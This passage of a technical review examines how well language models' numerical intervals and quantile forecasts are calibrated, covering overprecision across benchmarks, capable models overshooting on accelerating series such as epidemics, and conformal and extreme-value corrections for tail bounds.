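Some of the questions were also easier than real forecasts. One was how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 from the June crash of Air India flight 171. Another was how much climate finance rich countries had promised to provide each year by 2035, a figure they had settled in November 2024. Qin and Andriushchenko tried to filter out questions that a model could answer from memory or from the background note, but these two are among their published examples. Such questions probably raise coverage, so the models might do worse on quantities that nobody knows yet.

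To compare widths as well as coverage, they applied the interval score to logarithms, so that the penalty for missing by a factor of two is the same for a question about silver as for one about deaths. If a model answers "100 to 200" and the truth is 300, the score with natural logarithms is ln 2 + 20 × ln 1.5, or 8.8, and nearly all of it is the penalty for missing. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.3. GPT-5.1 had almost the same coverage but a clearly better (lower) score. Sonnet 4.5 gave wide intervals that still missed a third of the time.

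### Wording, reasoning and search

Stating a probability level in the prompt improved coverage. GPT-5.4's coverage was 68% when the prompt asked for an interval without naming a probability, and 75% when it specified 90%. Opus 4.6's coverage rose from 67% to 74%. Both models' interval scores also improved by more than a third, so the gain didn't come only from wider intervals. A prompt with no stated level leaves unclear what kind of range the model should give. Asked for Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, which nobody can check for calibration because it has no probability attached.

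More reasoning helped some models. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort of four models in the setting with a background note.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 77.1% | 65.4% | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Medium | 78.4% | 69.7% | 71.4% | |
| High | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.7% | 65.0% |

Opus 4.5 scored seven points higher at high effort than at low effort. GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort, but the differences between its effort levels are small enough to be due to chance.

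Access to news articles helped the weaker models most, especially GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek v3.2, but it doesn't seem to have helped every model. GPT-5.1's intervals contained 76% to 78% of the answers with only a background note and 74.6% with search. Sonnet 4.5's contained 70% to 73% without search and 68.0% with it, possibly because reading more articles narrows a model's intervals without making its estimates much more accurate. Brown's subjects, who received years of historical data with each question, also gave ranges that were too narrow.

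Across all models, coverage fell from about 86% on questions where the model searched once to 65% where it searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute the drop to question difficulty, since a model keeps searching when it can't find the answer. An assessor could treat repeated searches as a warning that the interval is less reliable.

### Higher levels and larger quantities

Qin and Andriushchenko compared three models' intervals at the 80%, 90% and 95% levels. At higher levels, all three models gave wider intervals, but coverage fell further short of the target. If errors followed a normal curve, a 95% interval would need to be only 1.19 times as wide as a 90% interval, and the models did not reliably make even that adjustment. On the same assumption, a 99.99% interval would need to be 2.4 times as wide as a 90% interval, and it would need to be wider still if errors had fat tails.

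Coverage also fell as quantities grew. Most models' intervals contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10. For values above 100,000, most models' intervals contained less than 65%, and several models' contained less than half. This is a serious problem for estimates of deaths or financial losses in a catastrophe, which are usually large numbers.

Part of this decline may come from grouping the questions by their true answers, which introduces the same bias as judging forecasts only after disasters. The effect is probably small here, since whether an answer is in the millions depends mostly on what the question asks about. Grouping by the model's median forecast would avoid the problem.

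Models also gave wider intervals on questions where their estimates were further off, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the intervals reflect difficulty. Qin and Andriushchenko divided both the width and the error by the true value, so an unexpectedly small true value makes both ratios large. The two ratios would tend to rise together even if the widths were unrelated to difficulty.

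### Older models and the requested level

Two studies from 2025 tested older and smaller models and found that asking for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. In FermiEval, the benchmark from Epstein and colleagues, models answer questions from Science Olympiad, a US school competition. Each answer is a power of ten, so the answer to "how many pounds of ants are there on Earth?" is 11, meaning 10¹¹. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small version of Grok.

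Bahaj and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini for intervals around numerical answers in finance, medicine and general knowledge. Both studies include GPT-4o-mini, so their results for it can be compared.

| Requested level | Finance | Medicine | General knowledge | Orders of magnitude (FermiEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 60% | 69% | |
| 80% | 18% | 61% | 68% | |
| 90% | 19% | 60% | 68% | 63% |
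| 95% | 21% | 60% | 67% | 59% |
| 99% | | | | 64% |

On medical questions, GPT-4o-mini looks perfectly calibrated at the 60% level and badly overprecise at 95%, because it gives much the same intervals at both levels. On general knowledge, its 60% intervals were too wide and its 95% intervals too narrow. Telling the model to reason step by step raised coverage on general knowledge to about 80%, again regardless of the level requested. Testing at only one level can therefore make such a model seem calibrated when its intervals don't depend on the requested level.

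Epstein and colleagues tested confidence levels up to 99.8%, which is unusually high for a test of this kind, and found that coverage stayed roughly flat as the level rose. At the 99% level, models' intervals missed about 35% of answers. The upper end of a 99% interval should be a 99.5% quantile, which the true answer exceeds only 0.5% of the time. If the misses split evenly between the two ends, the true answer exceeded it about 17.5% of the time, or 35 times too often. A later section covers the corrections they tried and their theory that models reason as if the tails had been cut off.

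The misses were also large. At the 99% level, the interval score adds 200 points for each power of ten between the true answer and the nearest end of an interval that misses it. GPT-4o-mini averaged 238 points and missed 36% of the time, so its misses averaged about three powers of ten, or a factor of a thousand. A few enormous misses could account for much of that average, since the true answers ranged from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰.

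But some of the official answers may be wrong. Epstein and colleagues give 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. The state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres, and a penny in a square grid takes up 3.6 square centimetres, so the number is closer to 3 × 10¹⁴. A model that answered "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" would be right but lose points. Such errors matter most at high confidence levels, because if even 2% of the official answers are badly wrong, well-calibrated 99% intervals will seem to miss too often. But the errors can't explain why coverage stayed flat, since wider intervals should have contained more of the official answers, right or wrong.

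The near-zero correlation that Bahaj and colleagues found between requested level and interval length is weak evidence on its own. The true answers in their general-knowledge set run up to nearly 10 trillion, so a few questions with huge answers dominate any calculation that uses raw lengths. Even if a model doubled the length of every interval when the requested level rose from 60% to 95%, the correlation would be close to zero. The flat coverage is stronger evidence, and Bahaj and colleagues reached the same conclusion with two measures of relative length.

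The most likely reason Qin and Andriushchenko found some widening is that they tested newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5, which reason at length before answering. Their questions and measures also differed, so a direct test would need to give old and new models the same questions. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Qin and Andriushchenko found that coverage generally improved with each new generation of a company's models, but GPT-5.4 covered only 0.7 points more than GPT-5.1, which could be chance, and had a worse interval score.

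### Confidence in an answer

Researchers more often test how sure a model is that its answer is correct, which is simpler than testing interval coverage. A model that assigns 80% confidence to its multiple-choice answers and gets 80% of them right could still give very poor intervals for a sum of money, because it has to estimate how far the truth could lie from its best guess.

In their preregistered study, Michael and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy depended on question difficulty. The 11 models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 59% right. On easy science and reading questions, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern, which also appears in people, the hard-easy effect. It arises when confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. For example, a forecaster who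 always claims 80% confidence will look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

The questions about age at death show the effect most clearly, because Michael and colleagues could make them harder or easier just by changing the margin of error. When a guess had to be within one year of the truth, the models estimated their chance of success at 34%, but the true chance was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they estimated 81%, but the true chance was 92%.

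These last figures suggest that a model's error in the tail depends on how the assessor asks. The models overstated the chance that the outcome would fall outside the 20-year range, putting it at about 20% when it was 8%. Models that produce their own intervals make the opposite error, and the outcome falls outside those intervals more often than it should. People also do better when they judge a range than when they produce one. But a 20-year margin does not reach far into the tail, and a model that overstates an 8% chance might not overstate a chance of 1 in 10,000.

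Reasoning models did much better than the others on this task. Their stated confidence averaged 54%, the same as their average chance of being right. The other models' stated confidence averaged 67%, but their average chance of being right was 53%. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 among reasoning models and 0.48 among the rest. Claude Haiku 3, one of the weakest, gave about 80% confidence on average and hardly varied it with difficulty. These results support the idea that newer models adjust their intervals to the requested level because they reason better about uncertainty in general.

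Models also tend to give round numbers. The non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and the reasoning models did so in 61%. A model that gives only multiples of 5% can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, because the closest values it can give for either are 0% and 5%.

The way companies train models to follow instructions seems to make overconfidence worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six openly available models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by about four percentage points on average, but the typical gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13 points. When asked how likely an answer was to be correct, the trained models gave a probability 18 points higher, on average, if the answer appeared as their own than if the same answer came from the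 user.

An assessor could try the same method with intervals by presenting a model's interval as somebody else's and asking the model how likely the interval is to contain the true value. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, so the benefit might not carry over to intervals.

### Other ways of asking

The format that works best for people may not work best for models. One explanation for why people do better with separate bounds is that the second question makes them search their memories again, which a model may not do. People's preference for giving informative answers might carry over to models, since models learn from human conversation and from people's ratings of their answers. To find out which format works best for models, researchers need to ask the same models the same questions using single ranges, separate bounds, bins and odds, and count how often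 the true value falls above the upper bound.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) compares asking for one probability with asking for five plausible values, each with a weight, and finds that asking for five does not uniformly reduce bias. One version requires five different values, while another allows repeats. Requiring different values makes a model appear uncertain whether it is or not, which is the objection Hu and Simmons raised to bins. Some of the prompts also restrict answers to eight evenly spaced probabilities, which makes them useless for rare events because the lowest option above zero is 14.29%.

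An assessor can instead ask for a whole distribution. One prompt in *OpenEstimate* (2025) has the model choose a normal, lognormal or beta curve and supply its parameters. The assessor can then calculate any quantile, including the 99.99% quantile, but has to trust the model's choice of curve, which affects the tail as much here as it did in the ice-sheet panel's estimates. The parameters are also easy to get wrong. The prompt includes a warning that entering 30 as the first parameter of a lognormal, when the intended value is $30, sets the median at about $10 trillion.

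### Level with the professionals

AI systems appear to do much better in forecasting tournaments than in these tests. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, programs that use language models to research and answer questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking.

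The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on another benchmark, although it relies on superforecasts from 2024 and a statistical extrapolation to newer questions. Alexander also considers AI forecasters equal to or better than the best humans on traditional questions, and estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems.

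These results do not show that the bots' tail bounds are reliable. The comparison only measures the teams against each other, so two teams that make the same mistake still tie. Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, for example.

Errors about rare events also barely affect tournament scores. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, multiplied by 100. Suppose ten of the 63 yes-or-no questions in the spring comparison concerned events with a true chance of 1%, and the bots gave each of them 0.1%. This tenfold underestimate would lower the bots' expected average on those 63 questions by about 0.2 points. That is too small to detect, since Metaculus reports that the 95% confidence interval for the teams' overall difference that season ran from a bot deficit of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. There is also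 a 90% chance that none of the ten events would happen, in which case the underestimate would raise the bots' score.

Numerical questions are closer than the other types to what a risk assessor needs. In spring, the bots beat the professionals on them by 3.47 points but lost on the other types. However, there were only 21 numerical questions, and Metaculus gives the result little weight. Even if all 21 outcomes had stayed below the bots' upper bounds, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the bounds' failure rate at about 14%.

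The team forecast also differs from the answer an assessor gets from one prompt. On numerical questions, Metaculus averages the ten bots' distributions, which makes the combined distribution wider than most of the individual ones wherever the bots disagree. The bots also do a lot of work before that step; the spring winner, by its developer's account, ran several research processes and combined several forecasts for each question. A single model that answers one prompt with a range has none of these advantages, which may partly explain why bots match professionals while the models in QuantSightBench missed so often.

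Most tournament questions are also about what will happen within a few months, whereas risk assessments often concern what would happen under some condition, such as how much damage cyberattacks would do if a developer released a new model. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually.

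## Language-model forecasts when growth can suddenly stop

In most tests, more capable models give better forecasts. In May 2026, Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute reported an exception. When a quantity grew faster and faster and might then reverse, as in an epidemic or a financial bubble, more capable models made worse forecasts, mainly because some of their upper quantiles were enormously too high. The study's coverage figures show that outcomes also exceeded the models' upper quantiles far too often, which is consistent with the evidence that models' intervals are too narrow.

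### Forecasting a simulated world

The main experiment uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the set-up. A model reads a report of about 300 lines on a game at turn 60, including the history of each civilization's treasury, population and territory. It then forecasts their values 30 to 210 turns later, and continuing the game provides the actual values. Because each game is new, no model can have seen the outcome in training.

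For each quantity, the model gives its 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, and the researchers estimate the CRPS from those five values. Models scored almost perfectly when asked for numbers already in the reports, so misreading the reports doesn't explain the errors.

Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. The 29 models in their study scored from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). They correlated the models' ranking on this index with their ranking on accuracy. A correlation of +1 means that the more capable of any two models was always more accurate, and −1 that it was always less accurate.

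The correlation was +0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and −0.42 for forecasts 210 turns ahead. For the 90% quantile alone, it fell from +0.78 to −0.57.

The reversal appeared only for quantities that can collapse. Treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of cases, and their correlation at the longest horizon was −0.46. The correlation was also negative for territory, population and number of cities, which declined in 35% to 48% of cases. It was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for a civilization's overall score. Of the six results, only the one for treasuries was hard to explain by chance, but the pooled correlation for the four quantities that can collapse was −0.50.

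The pattern doesn't depend on one company's models. Removing any single provider left the overall correlation negative, and keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 release families strengthened it to −0.68. The small number of games is a bigger weakness. Each horizon has about 330 questions, but they come from only 11 games by Lee and colleagues' count. The study's confidence intervals account for chance in the selection of models but not in the selection of games.

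### Epidemics and straight lines

To isolate the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics. Each spread through a population of at most a million, and an intervention later cut transmission by 30% to 70%. They gave the models 60 days of unlabelled numbers and had them forecast up to 210 days ahead.

Extrapolation fails badly on such a series. If daily cases keep growing by 10% a day for another 210 days, they multiply by about 490 million. In a population of a million, ten cases a day would become 4.9 billion a day.

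The correlation between capability and accuracy on these epidemics was −0.62. It was +0.61 on a control series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop, and +0.70 when that drop was permanent. A drop alone therefore doesn't cause the failure. Merrill and colleagues conclude that more capable models detect accelerating growth more precisely and then forecast too confidently that it will continue. They did not test accelerating growth that never breaks, where the same confidence might have made the forecasts more accurate.

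### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States between 1928 and 1962, before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues used every state and season with enough data, 1,339 series in all, without selecting for severe outbreaks. The correlation was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 for 20 weeks.

This result is more fragile than the one from the games. Dropping the three Mistral models, which were among the most accurate, weakens the 16-week figure to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Each model's score is also an average in raw case numbers, so a few absurd forecasts can dominate it. The Mistral models' average error was around 400 cases, while three other models averaged more than 100,000.

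Capability and accuracy were also negatively related for COVID-19 in 60 countries (−0.51), house prices in 19 metropolitan areas and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The housing and hyperinflation samples are small. Merrill and colleagues also chose all three subjects because growth had already reversed, so these results can't show how often a model would fail in ordinary use.

They found no clear relationship for influenza. Flu cases also accelerate and then fall, so the proposed mechanism predicts a failure there too. Evidently, that pattern is not always enough to cause a failure.

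### Larger models and post-training

Models from different companies differ in more than capability, so Merrill and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. They tested each size before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Each version continued the same 100 artificial epidemics ten times. These are the average CRPS values for forecasts 210 days ahead, after dropping the most extreme series at both ends.

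| | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 3,100 | 67,000 |
| After post-training | 1.1 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Larger size and post-training both made the forecasts worse, and post-training had a greater effect on the larger model. Post-training raised the error at least tenfold on 41% of series for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. On straight-line series, all four versions had average errors between 5.8 and 7.3.

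This comparison is better controlled than the one across companies, but less like how a risk assessor would use a model. Llama received a string of numbers, with no question or instructions, and continued it. An assessor who asked for the plausible number of cases in a city would at least notice an answer larger than the city's population. Post-training also combines several kinds of training, so the experiment can't identify which of them made the forecasts worse.

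### What prompts and reasoning changed

Merrill and colleagues tried neutral and cautious wording, prompts that named the subject, and prompts that described it only in general terms. None restored calibration across most subjects. Naming the subject removed the problem for COVID-19, reduced it for measles, house prices and the artificial epidemics, and had no effect for hyperinflation. A general description also reduced the problem for measles.

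The success with COVID-19 may not carry over to new risks. A model told that a series is COVID-19 cases in a particular country might remember when cases fell, which it couldn't do for a future pandemic. But memory didn't help with hyperinflation. When asked directly what was happening in a country at the time, four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases, including all 12 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their quantiles were still badly calibrated, and an explicit cue about the change of regime made calibration worse.

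More reasoning didn't solve the problem either. Among the 11 models that reasoned before answering the game questions, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, more negative than for the whole group, although with so few models the difference could be due to chance. Most models answered the measles questions with little or no reasoning. When Merrill and colleagues reran three of the strongest models with extended reasoning on eight named measles seasons, the correlations at 16 and 20 weeks changed by less than 0.03.

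The failure appeared both when models stated quantiles and when Llama's forecasts came from repeated continuations. The study did not try the bins or adjustable intervals that psychologists have tested on people.

### How a yes-or-no score misses the overshoot

More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. To check whether the type of question explained the difference, Merrill and colleagues used the five quantiles the models had already given to derive yes-or-no forecasts of whether each quantity that can collapse would exceed its median outcome across the games. The correlation between capability and score was +0.50 when these forecasts were scored with the Brier score, and −0.51 when the same quantiles were scored with CRPS.

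The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, so it can be poor even when the Brier score at a single threshold looks excellent. Suppose a model's 90% quantile for weekly measles cases is a million, and the actual number is below 2,000. The model has assigned at least a 10% chance to exceeding every threshold between 2,000 and a million. A forecast of 10% has a Brier loss of only 0.01 at any one of those thresholds, but across nearly a million of them the losses add up to about 10,000 cases.

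The measles results fit this explanation. Merrill and colleagues computed Brier scores at nine thresholds, from the 10% to the 90% quantile of actual outcomes, and more capable models did better at every one. These models' poor CRPS must therefore come almost entirely from thresholds above the 90% quantile, where they gave too much probability to numbers that almost never occurred. Questions about catastrophes concern similarly extreme thresholds.

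The study recommends scoring forecasts with the CRPS or logarithmic score, or with Brier scores at a range of thresholds in the upper tail. The measles result shows that these thresholds need to extend beyond the 90% quantile of outcomes, since a range that stopped there would have missed the failure. Many forecasting benchmarks, including ForecastBench, could also miss it because they use only yes-or-no questions.

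### Too high and too low at once

Merrill and colleagues' main result concerns upper bounds that are too high, whereas overprecision makes upper bounds too low. Yet their coverage figures, averaged over all the models, look like ordinary overprecision.

| Outcomes at or below the stated quantile | If calibrated | Game quantities that can collapse, 210 turns ahead | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
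| 50% quantile | 50% | 44% | 10% |
| 90% quantile | 90% | 61% | 21% |

Outcomes exceeded the 90% quantile 39% of the time in the games and 79% of the time for measles, when the rate should have been 10%. Merrill and colleagues describe outcomes that reach the upper tail as rare, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

More capable models gave wider intervals, and the coverage of their 90% quantiles was closer to 90%, with correlations of +0.53 in the games and +0.54 for measles. But their losses were worse because their overshoots were huge.

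A made-up example shows how a model can have safer bounds and a far worse score. Suppose four of ten outbreaks cause 1,500 cases each and the other six cause 500 each. Model A gives a 90% quantile of 1,000 for all ten. Model B gives 2,000 for nine outbreaks and a million for the tenth, which is one of the small ones. Four of the ten outcomes exceed A's bound, and none exceed B's. But A's total pinball loss is 2,100, while B's is 100,900, nearly all of it from the million-case forecast.

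So the study doesn't show that language models have stopped being overprecise, or that an assessor should lower their upper bounds. Lowering every bound by the same factor would make the already frequent misses more frequent. The forecasts need to distinguish series that will keep growing from those that will stop, and a uniform correction can't do that.

Lee and colleagues found that by turns 240 to 270, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10% quantile. For a treasury, the lower bound matters because the disaster is a collapse. Across the quantities that can collapse, more capable models were no better calibrated in the lower tail, with a correlation of +0.01.

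### Whether a high bound is prudent

A bound that is too high can be a sensible precaution. If a hospital can cheaply arrange to borrow extra beds, planning for twice the likely peak costs little, and patients could die if it has too few. The more capable models' wider intervals reduced the number of misses.

But an enormous bound is useful only if someone can act on it. A forecast of billions of cases in a city of a million doesn't help a hospital decide how many beds it needs. If a model produces such bounds for any series that accelerates, an assessor can't use them to decide which risk deserves attention first. Repeated false alarms might also lead people to ignore the model when its warning is right. An assessor can cap a bound at a known limit, such as the size of the population, but the capped figure is then just that limit and carries no information from the model about the risk.

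The penalty for overshooting also depends on how forecasts are scored. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, point out that scoring forecasts on raw case numbers penalises overestimates of exponential growth more than equal underestimates. If the growth rate is wrong by r a day, the error after t days is e^(rt) times larger for an overestimate than for an underestimate. With r at 0.02, the ratio is 1.8 after 30 days and 67 after 210 days. Part of the worsening at long horizons could therefore come from this asymmetry. The straight-line control can't rule this out, because errors in a linear trend are not asymmetric in this way.

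Bosse and colleagues suggest also scoring the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes, which treats the two errors equally. In European COVID-19 forecasts, this changed the ranking of models because it penalized them more for missing the start of a rise and less for failing to foresee a fall after a peak. Merrill and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection and argue that the size of the overshoot is the failure a score should detect. Their argument is persuasive when costs rise in proportion to the forecast, as with a vaccine budget. The logarithmic scale is more informative when an assessor mainly needs to know whether an outbreak will kill thousands or millions.

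### A larger test with the opposite result

*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to an independent replication, suggests the opposite. It used the same game and the same five quantiles, but with 475 worlds and newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts reached 60 to 300 turns ahead. Across 11 models, general capability correlated with forecasting skill at +0.84 when models were shown the whole world, +0.67 when they were shown only what one civilization could see, and +0.92 in worlds with altered rules and settings.

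The scoring could account for much of the difference. Li and colleagues took logarithms of treasury and population, which shrinks the penalty for a huge overshoot. They also set a floor on the score for each group of quantities in each world. A model reaches the floor once its loss is twice that of a simple trend extrapolation, and larger errors don't lower its score further. Their scores also combine shorter and longer horizons, and Merrill and colleagues also found that capability helped at short ones. A fair test would score the new forecasts by horizon, in both raw and logarithmic units, without the floor.

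Newer models may also have improved. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that on many tasks where larger models had done worse, even larger ones did better again. Merrill and colleagues saw no such recovery, but the strongest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, which is now several generations old.

Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that overreaction persists in newer models. They edited saved games, for instance by destroying a city, and asked models how much the future would change. When the models could see the whole game world, all 11 did worse than a forecast of no change. Even when a model got the direction right, it predicted more than twice the real effect in 17% to 35% of cases. This matters for assessments of how much harm a particular event, such as the release of a new AI model, would cause.

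### Nothing beyond the 90% quantile

Merrill and colleagues asked for no quantile above 90%, so their study contains no direct evidence about 99% or 99.99% bounds. Pinball loss also penalizes overshooting far less at those levels, by 0.0001 per unit at the 99.99% level compared with 0.1 at the 90% level. If the bounds of models A and B were scored as 99.99% quantiles, B's loss would be about a twentieth of A's instead of 48 times as large. The ranking of real models could change in the same way, though each would presumably give different bounds if asked for a higher quantile.

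A forecasting system can also return a figure labelled as a 99% quantile without having estimated one. *t₀* (2026) describes a model for numerical time series that produces five quantiles, the highest at 90%. When a user requests the 99% quantile, the released software returns the 90% quantile. In tests, outcomes exceeded it 10.7% of the time instead of 1%. Attaching an exponential tail beyond the 90% quantile roughly halved the loss at the 99% level. However, such a tail starts from the 90% quantile, which outcomes already exceed 39% of the time in the game worlds, so a more extreme bound extrapolated from it would probably also fail too often.

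## Correcting a model's intervals by calibration, resampling and training

If a model's intervals are too narrow, an assessor can measure its errors on questions with known answers and widen new intervals to match. This works up to about the 99% level. Beyond that, the correction soon depends on a single extreme error, and then on an assumption about the shape of the tail. Other methods get a wider distribution from the model or train it to give better bounds, but they have similar limits.

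### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration widens every interval by an amount learned from past misses. Epstein and colleagues applied it to FermiEval. The assessor collects the model's intervals [L, U] on n calibration questions with known answers y, then follows these steps.

1. For each question, compute s = max(L − y, y − U). This is the distance by which the interval missed, and it is negative if the interval contained the answer.
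2. Sort the n values from smallest to largest.
3. For a target level of 1 − α, find the value in position k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For each new question, replace the model's interval with L − q to U + q.

The new interval contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α if the new question is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that it could equally well have appeared anywhere among them. The new question's miss is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 500 old questions and a 99% target, k is 496, so q is the fifth-largest of the old misses. The chance that the new miss is no larger than q is 496/501, or 99.0%, however badly calibrated the model was originally.

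This guarantee applies to both ends of the interval together, so an assessor who needs only an upper bound should use s = y − U and adjust only the upper end. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) does this for flood forecasts.

On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target for all three main models. Their average interval score fell by 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%.

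The corrected intervals were still very wide. At the 99% level, each power of ten by which an interval misses the answer adds 200 points to the score, and GPT-4o-mini's corrected score averaged 109. If exactly 1% of answers still fell outside their intervals, the average width plus twice the average miss was 109 powers of ten. Even if those misses averaged 30 powers of ten, the average interval would have spanned 49. A few enormous misses can cause this because the method adds the same q to every interval, and some of those misses may be due to errors in the official answers.

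Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, instead widened each interval in proportion to its width, so the correction was larger where the model was less certain. They asked 11 models for population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. After the correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, reasoning effort and dataset.

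They calibrated each combination separately, on at most about 30 answers. With 30 answers, k is 30, so the worst miss determined the correction. They flagged groups with fewer than 15 calibration answers as too small, but a finite correction at the 95% level requires at least 19.

### Where the correction becomes infinite

A finite correction at level 1 − α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration questions. With FermiEval's 500 questions, the highest level that allows a finite correction is between 99.8% and 99.9%.

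| Target level | Position k | Correction with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 476 | 25th-largest miss |
| 99% | 496 | 5th-largest miss |
| 99.8% | 500 | Largest miss |
| 99.9% | 501 | Infinite |

At the 99.9% level, the method would need the 501st of 500 values, so the only interval it can guarantee runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, which is useless. A finite 99.99% interval needs at least 9,999 questions.

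Just inside the limit, the correction depends heavily on which calibration set the assessor happens to draw. The guarantee holds on average over all possible sets, but any one set can give a correction that is too small. With 500 questions and a 99.8% target, there is a 5% chance that the true miss rate is 0.6% or higher, three times the intended rate. The rule of three applies again here because the corrected intervals contain all 500 calibration answers by construction.

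### When the catastrophe is unlike the calibration questions

The guarantee also depends on the new question resembling the old ones. Suppose an assessor calibrates a model on hospitals' past ransomware losses and then asks it about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. If the model's typical error on power grids is ten times larger, a correction learned from hospitals will be far too small, and adding more hospital questions won't help.

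Even when the new question comes from the same mixture as the old ones, the guarantee holds only on average across questions. If catastrophes made up 1% of the questions, 99% intervals could miss on every catastrophe and still meet the guarantee. Pasche and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every kind of case without further assumptions.

An assessor can give each calibration question a weight between 0 and 1 for its similarity to the new question. The weighted method also adds one imaginary miss of infinite size, with a weight of 1. If 500 questions each have a weight of 0.02, their weights add up to 10, and the infinite miss makes up one eleventh of the total weight. No finite interval is then possible above about the 91% level. This is appropriate when the calibration questions are barely relevant, but the assessor has to choose the weights by judgment, because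 the data don't show how similar, for example, a question about a hospital is to one about a power grid.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest miss

To get a finite correction at extreme levels, Pasche and colleagues fit a curve to the largest misses and extend it. They use the generalized Pareto distribution, which approximates the tail of almost any distribution above a high enough threshold. If u is the 95% quantile of the misses, the estimated quantile at a higher level τ is

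u + (σ/ξ) × [(0.05/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1],

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out.

With 500 calibration questions, only 25 misses lie above u, which gives ξ a standard error of about 0.2. That is too large to reliably distinguish a ξ close to 0 from a ξ of 0.4. At the 99% level, the estimate lies 1.6σ above u if ξ is close to 0, and 2.3σ above it if ξ is 0.4. At 99.99%, the distances are 6.2σ and 27.5σ.

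Pasche and colleagues allow for this by using the upper end of a confidence interval for the quantile. For a 99.99% bound, they can estimate the 99.995% quantile and take its upper limit at about 99.995% confidence. They tested the method on simulated heavy-tailed data with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and targets from 99.9% to 99.999%. When the starting quantiles were correct, the most cautious version met every target on average, but its bounds were often wider than necessary. With 1,000 cases and the 99.999% target, its calculation failed in up to 85% of runs. Taking the quantile directly from the fitted curve often gave too little coverage.

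They also forecast the daily flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of data for calibration and 38 for testing. At the 99.99% level, ordinary conformal calibration gave infinite bounds, while their method gave finite bounds that met the target. But only 1.4 exceedances were expected in those 38 years, and by the rule of three, even a record with no exceedances could only show that the failure rate was below about 1 in 4,600. They left out all data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much. Someone assessing a new technology can't do the same, because the period when conditions change is the one they need to assess.

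A simpler extrapolation corrects the time-series model from the end of the previous section. In *t₀*, Meyer, Sole and colleagues (2026) trained it only on quantile levels from 10% to 90%, so when asked for the 1% quantile, it returned the 10% quantile, and 10.9% of outcomes fell below that value.

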